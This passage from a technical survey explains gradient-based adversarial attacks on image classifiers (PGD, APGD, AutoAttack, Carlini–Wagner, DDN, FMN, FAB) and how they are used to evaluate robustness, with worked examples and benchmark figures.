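1. Choose a random δ within the budget and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Run the forward pass on x + δ. If the model gives a wrong answer, return this image and stop. Otherwise, store the image if its loss is the highest so far.
3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient g = ∇ₓL(x + δ, y).
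4. Turn g into a step of size α and add it to δ.
5. If δ is now larger than ε, replace it with the nearest perturbation of size ε.
6. Clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Go back to line 2. When the steps run out, check the last image and return the stored one if there is still no error.

Each step uses two queries. The check in line 2 uses no extra query, because computing the gradient requires that forward pass anyway. Without the check, a search could reach a misclassified image, continue past it and finish on an image that the model classifies correctly.

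In the one-pixel model from the previous section, f(s) = 0.5 − 5s + 10s², the answer is wrong when s is between 0.138 and 0.362. FGSM with a budget of 0.4 jumps over this interval. PGD with the same budget and α = 0.1, started at the original image, moves to 0.1 and then to 0.2, which is inside the interval. With α = 0.4, PGD fails because it jumps to 0.4, where the slope has the opposite sign, then jumps back to 0, and repeats this forever.

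A random start can break this pattern. If the search draws its start uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4 and keeps the step of 0.4, it finds the error about 56% of the time. With five independent starts, it misses the error only about 1.7% of the time.

### Steps and projections in three norms

Lines 4 and 5 depend on the norm. The dual-norm rule gives the step of size α that raises the loss most if the model is linear nearby.

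| Norm | Step | Projection when δ is too large |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α · sign(g) | cut every entry to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | α · g / ‖g‖₂ | multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | α · sign(gᵢ) in the coordinate i with the largest \|gᵢ\|, 0 elsewhere | move every entry towards 0 by the same amount λ, stopping at 0, with λ chosen so that the absolute values add up to ε |

In all three norms, the size of the step does not depend on the length of g, so a gradient with entries around one millionth gives as large a step as one with entries around 1. Only a gradient of exactly zero gives no step.

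The ℓ1 projection takes the most work to compute because the right λ depends on which entries become zero. Suppose δ = (0.10, −0.06, 0.01) and ε = 0.12. The absolute values add up to 0.17, which is 0.05 too much. Splitting this excess equally among the three entries would give λ ≈ 0.017, which is larger than the last entry. That entry therefore becomes 0, and the other two must each shrink by 0.02, which gives (0.08, −0.04, 0).

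Clipping to the pixel range in line 6 keeps the perturbation within the budget, because it only moves values back towards the original image. Lines 5 and 6 together give the nearest permitted image under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the permitted image they give may not be the nearest, and part of the budget can go unused.

Clipping can stop an ℓ1 search altogether. In the two-pixel linear example, suppose the second pixel starts at 0.95 and the budget is 0.16. The gradient is largest in the second pixel, so every step is spent on brightening it, even after clipping holds it at 1. The score then stays at 0.3, although also darkening the first pixel would reach the boundary with a total ℓ1 change of 0.15. An ℓ1 search therefore has to skip coordinates that are already at their limit. Moving one coordinate at a time is also slow in 150,528 dimensions, so it makes sense to split each step among several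 coordinates with the largest gradient entries.

### Training against the search

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks as well as to test them. Instead of a low average loss on the training images themselves, they looked for weights θ that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget problem. Standard adversarial training solves it approximately with PGD for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can do much harm. But PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a small value from PGD doesn't guarantee this, because the search may have missed a more harmful perturbation.

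Danskin's theorem guarantees that an update computed on perturbed images lowers the outer quantity if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the loss has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training works poorly when its inner search for perturbations is weak. Networks trained with FGSM at large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn to classify unperturbed images.

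"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a network on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, with one random start each time an image came up. Each weight update then takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against 20.

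Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such methods. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein later lowered its reported robust accuracy from 47.0% to 44.0%, a far smaller drop than they found for many other models.

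### Step size, steps and restarts

Each step must be small enough to follow the curve of the loss but large enough for the search to cross the permitted region in the steps available. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) used a step size of 0.15ε for most experiments, where ε is the budget, and 20 steps in white-box attacks, so the search could travel up to 3ε. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε and found that ε/4 worked best on average, although the best value varied between models.

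With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so further steps help less. Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations. Restarts explore more of the region, and an image then counts as robust only if every run fails. The results of Mądry and colleagues on their MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, show both effects.

| Steps per run | Accuracy after 1 run | Accuracy after 20 runs |
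|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The strongest setting takes up to 4,000 queries per image and lowers accuracy by 3.9 points compared with the weakest, which takes 80.

Another way to vary the runs is to aim each at a different wrong class. Any wrong answer still counts, so the target only guides the search. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The targeted runs found more errors on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, in one case lowering robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. They also used nearly twice as many iterations, which accounts for some of the gain. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts usually did better.

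### Which loss to climb

The loss is only a proxy for an error, and the choice of loss can matter more than any setting discussed so far. Croce and Hein compared three losses. Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits.

- Cross-entropy: −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- Logit difference: −z_y + (highest logit among the wrong classes)
- Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): the logit difference divided by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎

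Carlini and Wagner's logit difference and Croce and Hein's DLR are both positive exactly when the model is wrong. DLR divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which removes the scale of the logits. It uses the third-highest logit, z₍₃₎, because dividing by the gap between the highest and second-highest would give −1 for every correctly classified image. The targeted version replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits for a similar reason.

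The scale matters because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change any of the model's answers. The table shows the example logits from the first section scaled this way.

| Logits (first class correct) | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 20, 15, −10 | 0.0067 | −5 | −0.17 |
| 200, 150, −100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −50 | −0.17 |

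Cross-entropy nearly vanishes as the scale grows, and its gradient goes with it. The gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes i,

where p stands for the softmax probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, every coefficient in this expression is close to zero.

In exact arithmetic, small coefficients would be harmless because the step ignores the gradient's length. On a computer, however, they can become exactly zero. With two classes and a logit gap of 110, the wrong class has a probability of about e^−110 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as 0 and p_y as exactly 1. Both terms of the gradient are then zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, the attack stays where it started. The term with coefficient 1 − p_y vanishes at a much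 smaller gap, about 17, because p_y already rounds to 1 there.

The gradient of the logit difference in this example is ∇z_wrong − ∇z_y, which has no such coefficients. Dividing the logits by 10 also gives cross-entropy a usable gradient, because the gap becomes 11 and the probability of the wrong class rises to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Croce and Hein found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-18. The model had large logits, and nearly all entries of its cross-entropy gradient were zero. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. In their main test, a cross-entropy attack only reduced the model's accuracy from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 41.2%.

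Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best standard version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the logit difference and 50.5% with DLR. The last two losses performed almost equally on average, but on individual models the logit difference was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. For models trained under ℓ2, the choice of loss made little difference.

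Cross-entropy is still useful against classifiers that include randomness, which can give different answers to the same image on different runs. An image just across the boundary may be classified correctly on the next run, and cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right answer after the first error. Attacks using cross-entropy were the strongest single attacks on most of the randomized models that Croce and Hein tested. For these models, they averaged 20 gradients at each point to reduce the noise and continued the search after the first error.

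### A step size that adjusts itself

In Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD), the user chooses only the number of iterations. The search starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and halves the step at fixed checkpoints if progress has stalled. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They get closer together so that the search explores for a while before it starts to refine.

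At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far. It also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move, which damps sudden reversals.

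In the one-pixel example, the search with a step of 0.4 alternates between 0 and 0.4, so it raises the loss only on every other step. Ignoring momentum, the first condition would halve the step to 0.2 and return the search to 0.4, the point with the higher loss. The next step would then land on 0.2, where the classifier is wrong.

On real models, the gain from the automatic rule is modest. Under APGD, the 43 models' average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR, which is 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than under the best standard version of PGD. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by more than four points with either method. The rule's main benefit is that evaluators don't have to search for a step size for each model. It did better than all six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 to 37 of the 43 models, depending on the loss.

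### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks, two of them versions of APGD, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The first is untargeted APGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations. The second is APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation instead of the highest loss and also makes nine targeted runs of 100 iterations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

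Croce and Hein kept these settings fixed and tested 49 published models that use no randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, for which the two figures were within 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Results for four CIFAR-10 models show why combining attacks helps. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, at ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

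| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-18 with vanishing gradients | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| DenseNet-121 with a discontinuous output | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

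On the first model, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result. On the third, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial images, while two other attacks make the model fail on every image. The fourth model's output jumps as the image changes, so its gradients are unreliable. FAB fails completely on this model, and random search does best. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack ten restarts and twice the queries, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, so AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% still greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

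Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every error. In rare cases, a proof limits how much it can have missed. One MNIST model they tested has a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two, a range of 0.64 percentage points.

### Stopping early

PGD spends most of its time on images where it never succeeds. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied ℓ∞ PGD with a step of ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations per image. When it succeeded in getting an image misclassified, it typically needed two or three steps. On the remaining images it often cycled, usually by stepping outside the permitted region and being projected back to the same few points.

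Each step of PGD without momentum depends only on the current perturbation. If the search returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same steps, so further iterations cannot find a misclassification. Doldo and colleagues store a short code (a hash) for each perturbation and stop the search as soon as one recurs. This gives the same robust accuracy as the full run, and the hashing adds little computation.

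Doldo and colleagues tested 12 robust models. For a ConvNeXt-L network on ImageNet, the total number of iterations fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million, a 91% reduction, while robust accuracy stayed at 58.15%. The reductions ranged from 42% to 92% on the five ImageNet models and from 46% to 96% on the three CIFAR-10 models. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was about 96% for two models and less than 2% for the other two, because PGD rarely entered a cycle within 1,000 iterations on those two. The baseline was a version of PGD that already stops at the first error, a check that they say is missing from the standard implementations in three popular libraries.

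A cycle proves only that this run is stuck. In the one-pixel example with a step of 0.4, cycle detection would stop after two steps and record no error, although one exists within the budget. It also missed errors in a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100, where it saved 96% of the iterations but gave a robust accuracy of 48.2%, compared with AutoAttack's 42.7%. Restarting from a random point after each cycle lowered the figure only to 47.9%. On ImageNet the method came closer, within one percentage point of the leaderboard's figure on four of the five models. Because it needs little computation, it can serve as a first pass that removes easily attacked images before a stronger attack runs.

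Doldo and colleagues claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than APGD, but their evidence is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 model, they report 69.4% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 62.0% under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.7% on the same model with the same kind of APGD attack, so the gap probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD.

### The present standings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every model under the same budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The model of Mądry and colleagues ranked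 79th, with 44.04% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Progress at the top seems to have slowed. The newest entries, including the leading model, date from 2024, though this may partly be because fewer people submit models. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, the RobustBench leader had 42.67% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* finds that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

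The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model, which can change the rankings. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on CIFAR-10. It adds a component that interferes with the gradients, and when evaluators replaced that component with a smooth approximation in the backward pass and ran APGD again, its accuracy fell to 73.10%. It now ranks second. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators tested it with perturbations that APGD had found on the model it was built from.

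## Searching for the smallest perturbation

The minimum-norm problem is hard mainly because the perturbation must change the label. An image either meets this condition or doesn't, so the condition has no slope for a gradient search to follow. A simple projection can enforce a limit on the perturbation's size, but not a change of label. The L-BFGS attack replaced the condition with a loss, balanced the loss against distance with a constant c, and repeated the whole search for many values of c. The Carlini–Wagner attack improved the loss but still searched over c. Later methods differ mainly in how they avoid searching over c.

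### A penalty that stops at the boundary

For a chosen target class t, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The user can raise κ to require a more confident error. For the smallest perturbation, κ is 0, and f is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of the largest other logit, or 0 if it doesn't fall short. The untargeted version uses the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the largest wrong-class logit. Here c multiplies the loss, whereas in L-BFGS it multiplied the distance, so a larger c now gives more weight to causing an error.

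The two-pixel linear example shows why it matters that f stops at 0. Along the steepest direction, the objective for a perturbation of length s is s² + c · max(0.5 − 5s, 0). If c is below 0.04, the minimum is at s = 2.5c, short of the boundary at s = 0.1. For every c of 0.04 or more, the minimum is exactly on the boundary. With cross-entropy, only one value of c put the minimum there, because cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so a longer perturbation can still lower the objective.

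The threshold of 0.04 is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the gradient (2 × 0.1 / 5). The searcher doesn't know the distance in advance, and the gradient scales with the logits, so if every logit were 100 times as large, the threshold would be 0.0004.

On a real network, a very large c also makes the search worse. The first steps then go in the direction where f falls fastest, almost unaffected by distance, and the search can settle in a poor region. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and its perturbations grew larger with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. For 70% of images, the result was within 5% of what the best c would have given, and for 98% it was within 30%.

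They chose f after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. Cross-entropy produced perturbations 25% to 29% longer than the logit difference did. Three candidates that used the softmax probabilities without a logarithm failed on about half the images when the target was random. One of these was 0.5 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability. Near the original image, p_t is almost 0 and hardly changes, so c has to be about a million on average before the search moves at all. Once it has moved, the gradient grows quickly, and with the same c the distance term has almost no effect.

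### Keeping the pixels in range

The optimizer also has to respect the box constraint. Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a w of 0 gives mid-grey and a w of 2 gives 0.982. The search can therefore use any general-purpose optimizer. They use Adam, which adapts the step for each variable and reached equally good solutions faster than plain gradient descent.

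Clipping the pixels after each step gave perturbations about as short as those from the change of variable (3.41 against 3.47 for random targets). Clipping inside the objective gave longer ones, at 4.11, because a pixel that has gone far past the limit has a gradient of zero, so gradient steps can't move it back.

The result still has to fit into an image file with 256 levels per colour value. Carlini and Wagner round each value, and if the rounded image is no longer misclassified, they change one value at a time until it is. Many earlier attacks could ignore this step because their changes were much larger than those from rounding.

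### Other norms

The same objective works badly under ℓ∞. The gradient of the largest change affects only the one pixel that has it. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, a step reduces the first while the loss may increase the second, and they swap places over and over. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a limit τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(δᵢ − τ, 0).

The search starts with a limit of τ = 1 on the size of each change and multiplies τ by 0.9 each time all the changes are below it. The search ends when at least one change is not below τ.

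An ℓ0 count has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack starts with every pixel and removes them one at a time from the set it may change. It runs the ℓ2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributes to the error, and restores the pixel that contributes least. It then runs the ℓ2 attack again with that pixel held fixed, and repeats until the attack can no longer cause an error. The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues instead starts with no pixels and adds them in pairs.

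### How it compared with the first attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 images per dataset. The attacks in the table succeeded on every image unless a percentage shows otherwise, and the averages include only successful attacks.

| Norm and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, easiest class or untargeted | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
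| ℓ∞, random class | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| | Repeated sign steps | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ℓ0, random class | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| | Saliency map, two versions | 45 and 56 | 110 and 58 | too slow to run |

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 to 5 times as long. The comparison with FGSM is fairer than the one in the DeepFool paper, because here FGSM used the smallest ε that worked for each image. FGSM still failed on about half the small images and nearly all the ImageNet ones, because a single step rarely moves an image into one particular class.

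Under ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner's attack has only a small advantage over repeated sign steps. But with the easiest target on CIFAR-10, they report that repeated sign steps needed a change of about 0.008 and their attack about 0.009, an exception to their claim that their attacks find closer adversarial images on every dataset and in every norm. For untargeted errors on ImageNet, all three ℓ∞ attacks averaged a change of 0.004, or one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

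The main comparison leaves out L-BFGS. The closest substitute is the test of the seven candidate losses, in which cross-entropy, the loss L-BFGS used, gave longer perturbations.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence proposed by Papernot and others that had looked very strong. Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant T (often 100) before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also with its logits divided by T. In use, the second network runs without the division. Papernot and others reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

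Because training divided the logits by T, the second network learned to make them about T times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At that scale, gradients computed through the softmax round to zero, so L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM have no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by T or switching to the logit difference makes L-BFGS work again. FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

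Their own attacks use logits and succeeded on every image in all three norms. They conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This is fair for ℓ0, where the average number of pixels changed for random targets rose from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation length rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so the distilled network was harder to attack there, though far from the near-immunity its designers had reported.

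### What the search over c costs

In the comparison of the seven candidates, each image took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, for a total of 400,000 queries per image. Much of this work was unnecessary, because Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best c found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single c suits a whole test set. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. When the researchers limited the attack to 100 steps, with c either fixed or chosen in four short rounds, its perturbations became longer on all three datasets, and more than twice as long on ImageNet.

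### Separating direction from length

Their own method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no distance penalty and hence no c. It keeps a radius ε and places every trial image at exactly that distance from the original. With g as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, each iteration does the following:

1. Add a step of length α in the direction of the gradient: δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂.
2. If the current image already causes an error, shrink the radius: ε ← (1 − γ)ε. If not, enlarge it: ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
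3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius: δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂. Then clip the pixels.

The search uses the gradient of the loss to choose the perturbation's direction and adjusts its length according to whether the perturbed image fools the classifier. The loss is not traded off against the distance, so the scale of the loss doesn't matter.

In the linear example, the true minimum is 0.1 and the gradient is the same everywhere, so the direction is right from the first step. If the radius starts at 0.2 and changes by 5% at each step, thirteen shrinkages bring it to 0.1027, where the attack still succeeds. The fourteenth brings it to 0.0975, where the attack fails, so the radius grows to 0.1024 and the attack succeeds again.

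From there the attack alternates between success and failure. A shrinkage followed by a growth multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each pair lowers it by 0.25%. Nine more pairs bring the successful radius down to 0.1001. The next pair starts from a radius just below 0.1 and jumps back to 0.1049, so the attack has to store the best image it has found.

Rony and colleagues started at a radius of 1. From there, the example would need 45 shrinkages to fall below 0.1. They chose γ = 0.05 so that 100 shrinkages could reach the smallest change an image file can store, which is one colour value moved by one step. The step length α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01.

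They ran the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using ordinary networks. The table gives untargeted results and the time taken to attack the whole set on one graphics card. Mean lengths include only successful attacks, while medians count each failed attack as a large distance.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
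| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.40 | 1.41 | 54,007 | 14 min |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.46 | 1.45 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.97 | 2.29 | 98 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 30 min |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | not reported |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35.5 h |
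| | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 10 min |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | not reported |

DDN came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner result on MNIST and did better on the other two datasets, using less than 0.5% as many gradients in each case. Surprisingly, DeepFool's median on ImageNet was lower than DDN's, even when DDN had 1,000 steps (0.319). Rony and colleagues do not discuss this result, but rounding may explain part of it. DDN rounded its images to 256 levels in every iteration, and they mention no such rounding for DeepFool. A perturbation of length 0.32 changes an image of 299 × 299 pixels by a root-mean-square of only about a sixth of one level, so rounding makes a large difference.

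DeepFool did much worse on robust networks. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept an accuracy of 93.1% against DeepFool, compared with 73.0% against Carlini–Wagner and 69.9% against DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation found by any of the three attacks for each image lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so even DDN missed some successful perturbations that another attack found.

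### A radius for four norms

DDN works only under ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), uses the logit difference L, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong classes. L is negative when the model is wrong. The rule for updating the radius has three cases, where δ* is the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

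| State of the search | New radius |
|---|---|
| No error found yet | ‖δ‖p + L / ‖∇L‖q |
| Error found earlier, but the current image is classified correctly | ε(1 + γ) |
| Current image causes an error | the smaller of ε(1 − γ) and ‖δ*‖p |

The first case uses the dual-norm rule to estimate the distance to the boundary. On the linear example, it gives exactly 0.1 under ℓ2, 0.125 under ℓ1 and 0.071 under ℓ∞ before the search takes a step. On the curved one-pixel model, it gives the same estimates as DeepFool, 0.1 at the start and 0.133 once the search has reached 0.1. DDN would have to approach these values in steps of 5%.

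FMN then takes a step of length α down the gradient of L and projects the perturbation back only if it lies outside the radius. DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to fit the radius, which Pintor and colleagues argue keeps a search from exploring nearby images, especially under ℓ0 and ℓ1. For ℓ0, FMN's projection keeps the ε largest entries and sets the rest to 0. Both α and γ shrink along a cosine curve during the run, so the radius swings less and less around the boundary.

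FMN steps along the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length under all four norms, whereas PGD uses a different step for each norm. FMN's step is spread over thousands of coordinates and changes each one very little, so Pintor and colleagues needed initial step lengths of 10 to 1,000 under ℓ∞, compared with 1 to 10 under the other norms.

In tests by Pintor and colleagues, FMN improved most on other attacks under ℓ1. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the median ℓ1 distance was 3.04 with FMN and 3.75 with the best competitor, an attack that starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary. Under ℓ2, the median distances for the five attacks ranged only from 0.61 (FMN) to 0.67 (Carlini–Wagner). All these distances are smaller than a single run would typically give, because they take the best of 10 to 16 runs with different settings for each image. On one MNIST network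 with a proven robustness guarantee, DDN did better than FMN under ℓ2 (0.79 against 0.94). Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions around the images hinder FMN's first steps.

They also compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks, giving each attack 1,000 queries. FMN had the higher success rate in five of six cases and tied in the sixth. But the budgets were extremely small. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, for example, is a tenth of the smallest change an image file can store, so the result is weak evidence of how the attacks compare at the budgets that leaderboards use.

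Two later papers make parts of FMN adjustable. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lets the user choose the loss, the step-size schedule and how the gradient becomes a step. *HO-FMN* (2024) continues this work and starts the search with an infinite radius, so that it can explore before any limit applies.

### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

APGD is a strong attack under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but each run uses a fixed perturbation radius. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published APGD_min, which changes the radius during the run. It sets the first radius using the same dual-norm estimate as FMN. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure, it increases the radius. The rate of change decreases along a cosine curve.

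A step size that suits a radius of 0.2 is too coarse for 0.1, so APGD_min multiplies the step size by ε_new / ε_old each time the radius changes. It still halves the step size at APGD's checkpoints, but then restarts from the best adversarial image instead of the image with the highest loss. Under ℓ1, it also keeps APGD's exact projection onto images that satisfy both the radius and the box.

Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to divide 12,000 queries among a pool of minimum-norm attacks. The procedure gave APGD_min 9,000 queries under ℓ1 and 7,500 under ℓ∞, but only 2,900 under ℓ2. These shares measure how much APGD_min adds to the other attacks in the pool, not how strong it is alone.

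### Following the boundary back towards the image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses neither a radius nor a constant. Croce and Hein (2019) developed it from DeepFool in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Each DeepFool step goes to the point on the linearized boundary nearest to the current image, which may not be the point nearest to the original.

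FAB linearizes the boundary in the same way and picks the nearest wrong class, but it then computes two projections onto that hyperplane. One, P(xᵢ), starts from the current image, and the other, P(x), from the original. The next image is a mixture of the two:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − a) · P(xᵢ) + a · P(x), where a = min( dᵢ / (dᵢ + d₀), a_max ).

Here dᵢ and d₀ are the distances from the current and the original image to the hyperplane. When the current image is close to the boundary, a is small and the search stays near that image, because the linear approximation is only reliable nearby. The cap a_max is 0.1 in many of the experiments. In practice, FAB goes slightly beyond the hyperplane so that it crosses the boundary.

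After each error, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back to the original and continues:

xᵢ₊₁ ← 0.1x + 0.9xᵢ₊₁.

Suppose that in the linear example a search has found an error by darkening only the first pixel, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.167. DeepFool would stop there. FAB moves back by a tenth, which leaves it 0.01 from the boundary, so a = 0.01 / 0.11 ≈ 0.09. The mixture lands on the boundary at a distance of 0.148 from the original. After ten such rounds the distance is 0.1016, less than 2% above the minimum. With a = 0, the same ten rounds would reach only 0.110. (These figures leave out the slight overshoot.)

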